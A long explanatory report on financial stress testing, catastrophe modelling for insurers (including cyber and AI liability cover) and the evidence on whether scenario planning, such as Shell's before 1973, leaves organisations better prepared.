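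If every bank copies the same model, they will all make the same errors. Suppose the model underestimates losses on loans to warehouses. Each bank that uses it will find those loans cheap to hold, and soon all of them will own too many. When banks' own models differ, at least some banks are likely to avoid the mistake.

The United States has already tried a published stress test that regulators rarely changed. From 2002, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies, used one to set part of their capital requirement. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) found that the regulator never updated the model's estimates while the rule was in force and that the test assumed too mild a fall in house prices. The government took over both companies in September 2008.

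### The American dispute over severity

In December 2024, trade groups representing large American banks sued the Federal Reserve over its stress tests, complaining that the models were secret and the results unpredictable. Michelle Bowman, who now leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, largely agrees. She has criticised the tests for limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and the lack of a meaningful appeal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

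These objections are serious, because a capital requirement worth billions of dollars should not depend on an error that nobody outside the Federal Reserve can find. When the 2025 test showed a smaller fall in capital than in recent years, the Federal Reserve (2025) attributed part of the difference to unintended volatility in its own models. It has also lowered Morgan Stanley's buffer after setting it. Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor and the main critic of the reforms, supported that decision.

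Barr wanted the Federal Reserve to use the same power on requirements that were too low, according to American Banker's *Fed lowers Morgan Stanley's stress capital requirement*. Banks have no reason to ask for that, so they will report errors that raise their requirements but probably not errors that lower them. Public comment on the models will therefore mostly produce corrections that lower requirements, unless academics and consumer groups look for the other errors unpaid. In February 2026 six trade bodies sent a joint letter on the proposals, published by SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's association.

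In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's stress-test results over two years, and that October it proposed opening its models and scenarios to public comment. In February 2026 it voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could consider the comments first (Federal Reserve, 2026). The 2026 test therefore did not affect capital requirements. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the combined capital of the 32 banks covered fell less in the test than in any year since the system was reformed in 2020.

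This could mean that the banks had become safer or that the test had become easier. Barr (2026) complained that several changes to the models had made the test less severe, while the Federal Reserve (2026) described the models as largely unchanged. Running the banks' 2026 accounts through the 2025 models would show who was right.

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve's governors adopted the stress test reforms by six votes to one, with Barr dissenting (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The public will comment every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. Averaging starts in 2028. The Federal Reserve expects capital requirements to vary about 50% less from year to year, with no material change in their overall level (Bao 2026, *Fed Passes Stress Test Reform by Six Votes to One*, in Chinese). One change makes the test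 tougher for banks with large trading businesses, which will face two hypothetical market shocks and be assessed on the one that causes the larger loss.

Averaging alone would give roughly the 50% figure, even if the models had not become more accurate. If results vary independently from year to year, averaging two of them halves the typical annual change. The drawback is that the requirement reacts late. Suppose a bank takes more risk and its fall in the test grows from three points to five. Its buffer would be 4% in the first year, although the latest test would give 5% on its own. Adriana Kugler, then a governor, voted for the proposal but worried about relying on outdated information, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*.

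Barr argues more fundamentally that tying the test to capital requirements undermines it. In a speech that the Federal Reserve (2025) published in September, he proposed separating the two to make the tests as informative as possible. If capital requirements did not depend on the result, banks would have less reason to contest the scenario, and supervisors could change it every year without warning. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, similarly wants supervisors to use the tests flexibly to find weaknesses and press banks to fix them.

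A test without consequences could end up like the CIA's Red Cell memos, which were interesting but which nobody had to act on. It would work only if supervisors were willing to order fixes on their own judgement, and banks would find those orders even harder to predict than the old models. Neither side has shown that its design finds more weaknesses.

Britain has also eased its tests, with less dispute. The Bank now runs its main test of banks every other year, and it has lowered its benchmark for banks' Tier 1 capital, the broad measure, from 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%. The Treasury had asked the committee in November 2024 to look for ways to help growth. The committee cited safer bank assets and better measurement of risk to justify the lower benchmark, but warned that a materially lower level could reduce long-run output. Recent changes in both countries have mostly gone the way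 banks wanted, though this does not prove that banks have captured their regulators.

### Starting from the failure

In a reverse stress test, a bank starts from its own failure and looks for events that could cause it. The invented bank has £14bn of capital and a pass mark of £7bn, so a net loss of £7bn would take it down to the pass mark. Since it expects to earn £4bn, its losses would have to reach £11bn. If the other lines in the table stayed the same, it would have to lose £6.2bn on business loans, or a little over 10% of them. Its managers would then have to think of events that could ruin a tenth of their business borrowers, such as a war that closed the region's main export market.

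The method excludes mild scenarios, because a scenario that the bank survives does not count as an answer. It also draws on what managers know about their bank's weak points. Its main weakness is that the bank chooses the scenario, so managers who would rather change nothing can pick an event so extreme that no one would expect them to prepare for it. Banks also choose different events, which makes their answers hard to compare.

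The European Central Bank tried the method on a large scale in 2026. It told 110 banks to identify the geopolitical events that could cut their capital ratios by at least three percentage points. Using the same loss threshold for every bank makes the answers easier to compare, while each bank still chooses its own events. A bank that lends to factories might choose a trade embargo, and one that depends on foreign deposits might choose sanctions. Supervisors can then see whether many banks named the same event, which no single bank could know.

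### Exercises without a pass mark

A bank can pass every test and still damage the financial system when it acts to protect itself. Suppose ten funds each plan to raise cash in a crisis by selling £2bn of government bonds, but dealers are willing to buy only £5bn in total. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together the funds would be trying to sell four times as much as dealers would buy. The Bank of England uses system-wide exploratory scenarios to find such problems. Firms report what they would do in an imagined shock, and the Bank combines their answers. It has also begun separate scenario work on AI.

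The Bank of England's first exercise of this kind ended in 2024 and covered a sudden shock to financial markets, including the market in which investors borrow against British government bonds. In September 2025 the Bank published a discussion paper on making that market safer, for example by requiring borrowers to put up a minimum margin. That November, hedge funds were borrowing close to £100bn in the market, and a small number of them accounted for more than 90% of it. The exercise clearly influenced the policy agenda, but by July 2026 the Bank had not yet changed any rules. It had published the industry's feedback and was still weighing the costs and benefits.

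The Bank of England has acted faster in response to real crises. In 2022 pension funds that had borrowed to invest in government bonds had to sell them quickly, and prices spiralled down. The authorities then made these funds hold larger reserves, and in January 2025 the Bank opened a facility that can lend them cash in an emergency. When hedge funds cut their positions during the Middle East conflict in 2026, they amplified the moves in bond prices, but the market coped. The Bank attributed this partly to stronger pension and money market funds.

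The second exploratory scenario concerns a crisis in private markets, where investment funds buy companies or lend to them without going through a stock exchange or a bank. These markets have grown large over the past decade and have not been through a broad downturn at their present size. The Bank launched the exercise in December 2025 with 46 institutions, including banks, insurers and 17 managers of private funds. Those managers account for about a third of recent private buyouts in Britain and about half of private lending to companies there.

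The first stage established who owes what to whom. The fund managers reported on more than 520 companies, whose median debt is about six times their annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Only about 5% of the private loans fall due by the end of 2027, but half fall due by 2030, when the imagined downturn ends. A short scenario would therefore have missed the period when many companies must find new lenders. Each firm is now working out how the downturn would affect it and how it would respond, and the Bank will combine the answers.

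The final report should appear in the first half of 2027 and will not identify individual firms. Because no firm can fail the exercise, firms have less reason to hide their problems, and the Bank can ask about funds it does not supervise. But their answers are only statements of intention. A manager that says in a calm year that it would support its companies may well sell them in a panic, and the Bank cannot check until a panic happens.

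### A warning in private

The IMF's main answer to its failure before 2008 was the Early Warning Exercise, which G20 leaders called for in November 2008. The IMF runs it with the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Twice a year, the two bodies give finance ministers and central bank governors a confidential presentation on a few events that are unlikely but could do great damage, and on policies that might reduce the danger. The IMF also extended its Vulnerability Exercise to the advanced economies, which closed the most obvious gap the evaluators had found.

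In their reply to the evaluators, IMF staff listed the Early Warning Exercise among their improvements (IMF, 2011). They thought the larger challenge would be making sure the new work led to frank discussion, "at least in private when it is not possible to do so in public". Secrecy suits that aim, since staff had censored themselves partly for fear of embarrassing powerful governments. Another reason for secrecy is that a leaked forecast of a banking collapse might help cause one.

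Ministers hear the warnings, but the exercise does not require them to respond, so it depends on persuasion as much as the notes of Israel's devil's advocate did. The presentations stay secret, so outsiders cannot count how many of the imagined disasters nearly happened or tell whether any minister changed a policy after hearing about one.

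## How do insurers put a number on disasters they have never seen?

An insurer that sells hurricane cover in Florida has to set a premium and decide how much capital to hold, even if no hurricane on record has hit the streets where its customers live. Catastrophe modellers supply both figures. The IMF can warn ministers about a disaster without pricing it, but an insurer cannot do business without those figures, so its modellers have a stronger case for funding than most horizon scanners or red teams do.

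### From a simulated storm to a claim

A catastrophe model has four parts. The hazard part simulates events, such as hurricanes, and calculates the wind speed at each address. The exposure part lists the location, construction and value of every building the insurer covers. The vulnerability part converts wind speed into damage, using engineering studies and past claims. The financial part applies the policy terms, such as the share of each claim that the customer bears.

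A simulated hurricane with winds of 120 miles an hour hits a house worth £300,000. If houses of that type lose 20% of their value on average at that wind speed, the damage is £60,000. The customer pays the first £10,000, so the insurer pays £50,000. If the storm hits 10,000 such houses, the insurer pays £500m.

Averages can mislead, however. Suppose half the houses escape damage and the other half lose 40% of their value. The average damage is still £60,000, but the insurer pays £110,000 on each of 5,000 houses, or £550m. If every house loses 20% but builders raise prices by a quarter because a whole region needs new roofs, the bill is £650m. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that such effects deserve as much attention as the headline expected loss. It also warns that a model given poor data on buildings will produce "a confident, precise, and wrong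 answer".

Modellers simulate storms because the record is short. American hurricane records begin in 1851 and include only four mainland landfalls at Category 5, the highest strength. Modellers study how past storms varied in features such as landfall point, central pressure, width and forward speed. A computer draws new combinations of these features to build perhaps 100,000 simulated years of hurricanes. The result, called an event set, can include a storm as strong as any on record that is also unusually wide and hits Miami. The 1-in-200-year loss is the loss in the 500th-worst of the 100,000 years.

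Simulating more years makes that figure steadier but does not correct it if the modellers have misjudged how often such storms occur. Mossel and Ohannessian's proof about unseen kinds of outcome also applies here, because the estimated rates of the rarest storms depend partly on assumptions from outside the data.

### One overlooked event

A tiny event set shows how much can depend on those rates.

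| Event | Yearly rate | Loss | Share of yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1% | £500m | £5.0m |
| Medium | 2% | £200m | £4.0m |
| Small | 5% | £50m | £2.5m |
| **Average yearly loss** | | | **£11.5m** |
| Overlooked | 0.6% | £2,000m | £12.0m |
| **Corrected average** | | | **£23.5m** |

The average yearly loss is the sum of each event's yearly rate multiplied by its loss, and insurers use it as the starting point for the premium. They find the 1-in-200-year loss by working down from the worst event and adding up the yearly chances until the total reaches 0.5%. The large event alone has a 1% chance, so the 1-in-200-year loss is £500m. The small chance of two events in one year does not change this figure.

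Adding the overlooked event roughly doubles the average annual loss, but it quadruples the 1-in-200-year loss to £2bn because the event's annual rate of 0.6% is above the 0.5% chance that defines that loss. At a rate of 0.4%, the average would be £19.5m and the 1-in-200-year loss would stay at £500m. Even a century without the event would hardly help the modellers choose between the two rates.

Swiss rules make this jump less abrupt by using the average loss in the worst 1% of years. On that measure, the loss in the example is about £500m without the event, £1.1bn if the event has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, and £1.4bn if the chance is 0.6%.

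The loss from the overlooked event would also exceed the limit of the insurer's reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy for themselves. A company that relied on the first three events might buy cover for the part of any loss between £100m and £500m. It would then pay £100m itself in the worst event it knew about, but £1.6bn in the overlooked event, because the cover stops at £500m.

### The storm that sold the models

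Before 1992, American insurers estimated catastrophe losses from the premiums they collected and did not track how much property they covered, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Are insurers prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016). Reinsurers similarly judged a client by its share of the industry's premiums, a former modeller told Business Insurance (*Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew*, 2022). Meanwhile, coastal property values had grown rapidly during two quiet decades.

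Hurricane Hugo made matters worse in 1989. The strong storm struck near Charleston yet cost insurers only $4bn, so they took it as a guide to what a hurricane could do to a city. But its fiercest winds had crossed a thinly populated stretch of coast to the north. After Hugo, the industry still thought no hurricane could cost it more than about $7bn.

Karen Clark, the founder of Applied Insurance Research (AIR), had built a hurricane model that put the worst case as high as $60bn. Some companies were already using models, but "they really didn't believe the numbers", she later told Business Insurance.

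Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami on 24 August 1992. Within hours AIR estimated that insured losses could reach $13bn, but most of the industry was sceptical, according to Churney and Ma, writing for AIR. The industry took about nine months to grasp the figure, Insurance & Technology reports. AIR Worldwide's *25 Years Later* puts the final count at $15.5bn, of which $15.0bn was in Florida.

After Hurricane Andrew, 11 insurers failed according to AIR, 12 according to Fortune's *A new way to bet on disasters* (1997), and at least 16 according to a trade body cited in AXA XL's *Remembering Hurricane Andrew's lessons, 30 years later*. Fortune puts the unpaid claims at $400m. PropertyCasualty360 (2007) reports a figure of $500m, spread over nearly 25,000 claims, from an association of the funds that protect customers of failed insurers. AXA XL also puts the cost to insurers at $25bn, but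 that is probably the total damage, insured and uninsured. State Farm Fire & Casualty, the country's biggest home insurer, lost $4bn to Andrew and became insolvent, and its parent company had to rescue it.

Hurricane Andrew persuaded insurers to use catastrophe models, but it tested only part of what the models did. AIR made its estimate after the storm had come ashore, so the result showed how well the model turned a known storm into claims. Even AIR's upper figure was 16% too low. No single storm could show whether the model's yearly storm rates were right. Clark (1992), in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, also warned against treating Andrew as a freak, writing that it "was not the 'Big One'". The storm was compact and missed the most crowded areas, including Miami and Fort Lauderdale.

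Reinsurers adopted the models first, and ordinary insurers followed. Hurricane Andrew also encouraged the growth of catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. Those buyers want to know the odds, so they also came to rely on the modellers.

### Why insurers cannot ignore the result

The European Union's Solvency II rules and Britain's version, Solvency UK, require insurers to hold enough capital to withstand a 1-in-200 stress over one year, as Hymans Robertson's *Under Pressure* (2025) explains. The rules cover all of an insurer's risks together, including its investments. If the invented insurer faced only catastrophe risk, discovering the overlooked event would raise its requirement from about £500m to about £2bn.

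The Bank of England's *Life Insurance Stress Test* (2025) runs alongside the capital rules and, unlike the American bank tests, does not set capital requirements.

Lloyd's of London adds limits of its own. Lloyd's is a market in which separate syndicates, each with its own investors, sell insurance under a shared name. If a syndicate cannot pay its claims, a central fund that all the members support may have to, so members have a strong reason to police each other. Lloyd's also has a permanent catastrophe team, whose latest guidance lists twelve contacts, including specialists in natural and man-made disasters.

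Every Lloyd's syndicate must estimate its losses from a prescribed list of events. According to Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios*, these include two Atlantic windstorms in a row, a California earthquake, a British flood, terrorism and cyber attacks. For a syndicate with its own risk model, Lloyd's *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026) limits the loss from each event before reinsurance to 80% of the syndicate's capital plus expected profit, and the loss after reinsurance to 30%. If capital plus expected profit is £1bn, the limits are £800m and £300m.

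Syndicates must also devise two events of their own, covering the largest dangers missing from the list. Lloyd's exempts these from the limits if the syndicate has its own model. The exemption probably encourages honesty, because a syndicate that could be penalised for the events it devised would be tempted to make them milder.

Another Lloyd's rule would catch the cliff in the worked example. For syndicates with their own models, the 1-in-500-year loss may not exceed 135% of the 1-in-200-year loss, after reinsurance. With the extra event at a rate of 0.4%, the 1-in-200-year loss is £500m and the 1-in-500-year loss is £2bn, which is 400% of it, so a syndicate with no reinsurance would break the rule. The rule would not catch an event the modellers never thought of.

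Lloyd's therefore keeps changing its list. In January 2026 a panel of the Lloyd's Market Association reviewed work on a limited war in the South China Sea and a credit "doom loop".

Outsiders also check insurers' loss estimates. Reinsurers model a client's portfolio before they quote a price, because they will pay if the client has underestimated its losses. The rating agency AM Best compares an insurer's capital with its possible losses at several return periods, up to 250 years. An insurer that chose a model because it produced low loss estimates would have to convince both its reinsurers and AM Best.

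### A fire drill for 25 insurers

In May 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, ran a live crisis exercise for companies that insure property, cars and businesses. Its Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test covered 25 large insurers that together represent more than 80% of the sector, including the Lloyd's market.

The insurers did not know the events in advance. According to Insurance Times, the events included a cyber attack, a global financial downturn, an earthquake and a hurricane in the United States, and a British windstorm. The regulator released them over three weeks, and firms had to update their loss estimates and plan their responses as they went. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) reported that the regulator described the exercise as a "fire drill" and did not intend it to validate models.

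The regulator published the results on 23 November. According to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026), no insurer breached its capital requirement. The sector began with 183% of the capital it needed. The financial downturn did the most damage, cutting this to 158%, so investment losses reduced insurers' capital more than any of the hurricanes or earthquakes did.

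That result depended heavily on reinsurance, which cut gross losses by about 72%. On a £1bn loss, insurers would pay £280m themselves. If reinsurers paid only 90% of what they owed, the insurers' cost would rise to £352m, about a quarter more. No single reinsurer accounted for more than 10% of gross losses from any event, which makes widespread failure to pay less likely.

Support from parent companies was a weaker point. Several insurers shared reinsurance with other firms in their group or expected their parent to send money. The regulator did not test whether the parents could afford this in the same crisis. Before any such help, most participants would have breached their internal risk limits.

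The exercise tested whether people can act on incomplete figures, which a model cannot test. Firms that brought in specialists early and revised their assumptions generally coped better. Yet insurers had urged the regulator to rethink the format, complaining of heavy reporting demands, according to *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test* (Seers and Tinson, 2026). The regulator has no plans for another such test before 2029.

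### Floods nobody had modelled

In 2011, months of flooding in Thailand submerged several industrial estates north of Bangkok and stopped work at factories making cars and computer hard drives. Estimates of the insured loss range from about $12bn to $16bn, close to Hurricane Andrew's in the dollars of the time. Lloyd's put its share at $2.2bn. The big modelling firms had no Thai flood model, and many insurers had included flood in ordinary property policies without measuring how much flood cover they were providing in one river basin.

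Foreseeing the flood did not require advanced science, since the factories stood on a flood plain. Modellers work where insurers will pay for models, so they cover Florida hurricanes in detail and leave newer industrial regions until after a large loss. Lloyd's syndicates must devise two events for themselves, which is an easy way to look for such gaps, but only if somebody knows the factories are there.

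Estimates can change sharply even for well-studied dangers. In October 2005, after two severe hurricane seasons, the modelling firm RMS asked four scientists in Bermuda how many storms to expect. It then replaced the long-run average in its model with a forecast for the next five years. The new version, released in 2006, raised estimated average yearly losses by about 40% along the Gulf Coast and in Florida and the south-east. Paige St. John, a reporter at the Sarasota Herald-Tribune, calculated in 2010 that the change had opened an $82bn gap between the money insurers had and what they now needed.

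After Hurricane Wilma in October 2005, no major hurricane struck the American mainland until 2017. That does not prove the five-year forecast wrong, because luck has a large effect over so short a period. But homeowners paid higher premiums because of a judgement that four other scientists might have made differently. Florida created a commission in 1995 to review the models insurers use to justify their rates, a public check that most places lack.

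Lloyd's now asks each syndicate what would happen if losses from its most important danger, other than American windstorm, were 25% higher than modelled. It tests American windstorm separately. That allowance for error is useful, but smaller than the 2006 revision.

These errors matter more when insurers share them. Three firms have long dominated catastrophe modelling: RMS (bought by Moody's in 2021), AIR (owned by the data company Verisk) and CoreLogic. Suppose five insurers each use a model with a 10% chance of missing a particular event. The chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000 if the models' errors are independent, but 1 in 10 if the insurers all use the same model. Their reinsurers may use that model too.

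The same firms can also help both to set a test and to complete it. Verisk offered to support British insurers during the 2026 fire drill and said that it had worked actively with the regulator. CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models, designed three cyber scenarios for Lloyd's and offered syndicates its own software to calculate the losses. This saves everyone time, but anything CyberCube's staff fail to imagine will be missing from both the scenarios and the loss calculations.

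### Attackers who choose their targets

Every part of a catastrophe model is harder to build for cyber insurance. Unlike hurricanes, attackers study their targets' defences and change their methods when those defences improve. A rate based on the past ten years may therefore reflect weaknesses that companies have since fixed. The exposure data are also poor. In the 2026 test, several insurers had trouble finding out which technology suppliers their customers depended on.

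Policy exclusions can also fail to hold up in court. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the United States and Britain blamed on Russia, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4bn from its property insurers, who refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. American courts sided with Merck, and the last insurers settled in 2024. Any model that treated such an attack as excluded would have put the loss at zero.

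Shared suppliers pose the hardest problem. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a £1m claim, so the average yearly loss is £100m. If the claims are independent, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and the 1-in-200-year loss is only about £125m. If instead all the customers depend on one cloud company, which has a 1% chance a year of failing and causing every claim at once, the average is still £100m, but the 1-in-200-year loss is £10bn.

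Insurers can spread hurricane risk by covering both Florida and Japan, since one storm cannot hit both. But companies in the two places may run the same software, so a single failure could affect both. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. CyberCube put the insured loss between $400m and $1.5bn. The high estimate was nearly four times the low one even though the event had already happened, so estimates for an attack that has never happened deserve even less confidence.

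British insurers' estimates for the simulated ransomware attack in 2026 also varied considerably, and firms relied heavily on professional judgement. But their estimated losses after reinsurance were similar in scale to those from the natural disasters. Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, has warned that cyber insurance cannot keep growing sustainably without a clearer understanding of the risk (Hughes, 2026, *Cyber insurance growth challenged as rates fall and AI evolves*).

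Lloyd's has continued to use premium income alone to judge how much a syndicate's man-made catastrophe risk matters, and therefore how mature its risk management should be. Hurricane Andrew had already discredited that method for hurricanes. From 2027 Lloyd's will also use estimates of 1-in-200-year losses. These will be rougher than the hurricane estimates, but premiums are a poor guide to how many customers one event could hit.

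Lloyd's relies less on probabilities for war and for nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological attacks. Syndicates need permission in advance to cover most of these risks, and must report how much cover they plan to sell in each country and region. An insurer can limit its exposure to the cloud company in the same way. If it wants to lose no more than £1bn in one failure, it can cover 1,000 customers for £1m each, or 10,000 for £100,000 each. The insurer needs to know which of its customers depend on the cloud company, but doesn't need to estimate how often the company will fail.

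In 2023 Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies imagined a cyber attack on a major payments system that would cost the world economy $3.5tn over five years. Lloyd's *Research methodology* explains that such scenarios support creative thinking and do not feed into the mandatory ones. Their figures can therefore be bold, and syndicates do not have to hold capital against them.

### Selling and refusing cover for AI

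The record of AI losses is even shorter than that of cyber losses, and most known cases are small. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger about C$800 after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. An ordinary liability policy could cover a mistake like this without mentioning AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and it resembles the flood cover they included for free in Thailand.

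Some insurers have begun to remove AI cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. One WR Berkley exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point, so these requests are weak evidence of how many customers have lost cover. By October 2026 the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, was warning that AI exclusions could create uncertainty.

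Insurers may exclude AI disasters even if they don't think them likely. An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but could not afford an AI supplier's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. This is the cloud example with an AI model in place of the cloud company. Excluding the risk protects the insurer but leaves the loss with customers, who are usually less able to bear it.

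After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers similarly withdrew terrorism cover, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the largest losses. A Senate committee voted to renew that arrangement in September 2026. Insurers knew clearly what kind of event they were refusing to cover, and Congress had just seen one. AI has caused no comparable loss that would bring insurers and Congress together.

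Other companies sell cover for narrower AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, and insurers at Lloyd's launched a policy that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did at first. Armilla's example was a chatbot whose share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%.

The loss models for such policies start with tests of the product. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a year, 5% of its answers are wrong, and one wrong answer in a thousand leads to a £500 claim. The expected loss is £25,000 a year. At an error rate of 15%, it is £75,000. Engineers can measure the error rate before anyone sells a policy, so insurers have a firmer basis for estimating losses than they do for most cyber attacks.

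But this covers only everyday mistakes. A catastrophe model for AI would need a set of events, such as an update that makes a widely used model give dangerous advice to all its users, with a yearly rate for each. It would also need a list of which customers use which model, including those who use it through someone else's software. Testing one chatbot provides neither, and without the list insurers cannot even use the cruder method of capping their losses from a single failure.

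In October 2026, the Bank of England was considering whether to stress-test AI's effect on the financial sector (Rees, 2026, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*). The Bank could ask insurers which of their customers rely on each AI supplier and add up the answers across the market, as it already does for loans to private companies. No insurer can do that alone, and nobody would have to guess a return period.

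## Do crisis exercises and scenario planning leave organisations better prepared?

Supervisors make banks and insurers turn an imagined disaster into a capital requirement. Most other organisations only rehearse the disaster or write scenarios about it, and hope this will help them later. An exercise can change what people believe, what the organisation plans to do, and how well it copes with a crisis, but evidence of one of these changes is not evidence of the others. Researchers can study beliefs in a classroom, and changes of plan in an organisation's documents and budgets. To find out whether organisations cope better, they need to compare similar organisations that met the same crisis, some prepared and some not, and such comparisons are very rare.

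Much of the praise for foresight is based on opinion. In a survey reported by the World Economic Forum (2025), 97% of firms agreed that foresight supports learning inside the organisation. The firms were judging their own work, and the figure does not show whether they changed a plan.

### What scenarios do to people's judgement

Phadnis and colleagues (2015) searched the literature for experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement and found only three, all with students. Two tested how scenarios affected people's confidence and reached opposite conclusions.

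The third study, Meissner and Wulf's *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), gave 252 graduate management students a decision to make. It tested for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a manager might approve a plan that "saves 200 of 600 jobs" and reject one that "loses 400 of 600". Scenario planning reduced this bias, and it improved the quality of decisions more than the usual strategic planning tools did. But the students rated the quality of their own decisions, as Phadnis and colleagues point out, so the finding about quality is less certain than the finding about bias.

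MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a workshop for executives. Their strategic choices often changed greatly after they saw the scenarios, usually towards more flexible options, such as leasing a building instead of buying it. Their confidence in their choices did not change, so they may have learned something about the options without learning how uncertain the future is.

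*Overcoming strategic persistence* reports the experiment closest to a discontinuous scenario, a business game in which players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Players who imagined several futures were better at switching, though the effect depended on their earlier performance. Changing strategy in a game takes only a different move, whereas a manager has to persuade colleagues, move money and perhaps close something. In *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility*, participants answered questions about the organisation as well as themselves, and the study found no significant change attributable to scenario planning.

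### Do firms with foresight teams earn more?

Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that firms using scenario planning grew faster, made higher profits and earned more on their capital. Phadnis and colleagues, who summarise the study, warn that its design cannot rule out the reverse explanation, that stronger firms are more likely to take up scenario planning. This probably accounts for some of the correlation, since a rich company can afford a foresight team.

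Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, tried to get round this by waiting seven years. In 2008 they invited 467 large European firms to answer a questionnaire and got 83 usable replies. The questions covered how complex and changeable each firm's market was and how well developed its foresight was. Rohrbeck and Kum classed the 36% of firms whose foresight matched their need as "vigilant". Another 48% had too little foresight, and 16% had more than they needed, which Rohrbeck and Kum call "neurotic".

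Rohrbeck and Kum then looked up the firms' results for 2015. The vigilant firms averaged 16% profitability, against 12% for their industries. Firms with too little or too much foresight earned roughly 9% or 10%. Vigilant firms made up 63% of those in the top fifth of their industry and 24% of those in the bottom fifth. Their stock market value had grown by 75% on average, compared with 25% for the whole sample. The neurotic firms' value had fallen by 6%, the worst result of any group, but there were probably only a handful of them.

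In 2008 the most profitable firms were on average less well prepared than the least profitable, so the vigilant firms did not start out ahead. This counts against the idea that firms are vigilant simply because they can afford to be, but it also weakens another of the study's tests, which found that 40% of vigilant firms rose in their industry's ranking over the seven years, compared with 9% of the others. Firms that start near the bottom have more room to rise than firms near the top, so chance alone would produce some of that gap, though it would not explain why the vigilant firms finished ahead.

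The samples were also small. Only 70 firms had profit data, 42 had market values and about 20 in the ranking test were vigilant, so two or three companies could change the percentages considerably. Rohrbeck and Kum treated any gap above 15% as significant and did not run formal statistical tests. They also did not control for research spending or past performance, which they recommend for larger studies. A well-managed firm might well have both good foresight and, seven years later, good profits. The study is better evidence than a survey of satisfied users, but it does not show that opening a foresight team will raise a company's profits.

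### Shell before the oil shock

The best-known success story is the scenario group at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an oil embargo, and the price of oil soon quadrupled. Pierre Wack, who led the group with Edward Newland, gave his own account in *Scenarios* (1985).

Shell planned six years ahead and assumed steady growth. Studies in the late 1960s suggested that growth could not continue, because demand would soon exceed what the producing countries would want to sell. Wack's group turned this into scenarios, but the first set got no response from managers, who could not see what to do with them. In September 1972 the group presented new scenarios. One set included a break in supply around 1975, and another described the comfortable future managers expected, along with everything that would have to go right for it to happen.

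One of the comfortable futures, which Wack called the "three miracles", required Saudi Arabia to pump 24 million barrels a day by 1985 and countries with more revenue than they could spend to keep selling oil. It also required that there be no war or accident, since no spare capacity would remain. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% in each producing region. If there were five such regions with independent results, the chance of success in all five would be about 1 in 400. Managers could no longer treat business as usual as the safe assumption.

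According to Wack, before the embargo Shell's leaders adopted scenario planning in the central offices and larger national companies and decided to warn the governments of oil-importing countries. But a few months after the 1972 presentation, no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on it. Wack concluded that planners had to change how managers pictured their business, because a good document was not enough.

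The planners therefore used the 1973 scenarios to give blunt messages to particular groups. They told refiners and marketers, "Prepare! You are about to become a low-growth industry." They also added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the break came five or fifteen years late, so that managers could work out how much they would regret preparing too early. Shell already gave its national companies more freedom than its rivals did, and it now gave them still more, which Wack believed helped it adjust faster.

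Wack also wrote that the embargo itself convinced the managers who still had doubts. In his article, he names no refinery or tanker that Shell cancelled before October 1973 because of a scenario, and he does not compare Shell's results with those of other oil companies.

Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, is less flattering about its scenarios in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). The highest oil price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel, while he had privately told Shell's chairman to expect $10 to $12, which proved about right. Jefferson does identify an investment that followed from the early scenarios. In 1973 Shell bought half of a nuclear reactor business, partly because in one scenario coal and nuclear power replaced oil. The investment lost money. Shell later decided that the reactor could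 not be built at a profit, and its partner bought it out in 1981.

Historians disagree about how much credit Shell's scenarios deserve. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, reports the historian Bretton Fosbrook's view that the scenarios may not have affected Shell's operations at all, and that Wack and his admirers built the legend afterwards. Turnbull thinks Wack's papers show that the scenarios did have an influence, but adds that other oil companies were also warning governments of shortages. Madureira gives Wack and Newland more credit, naming them and the American official James Akins as three men who had guessed what was coming.

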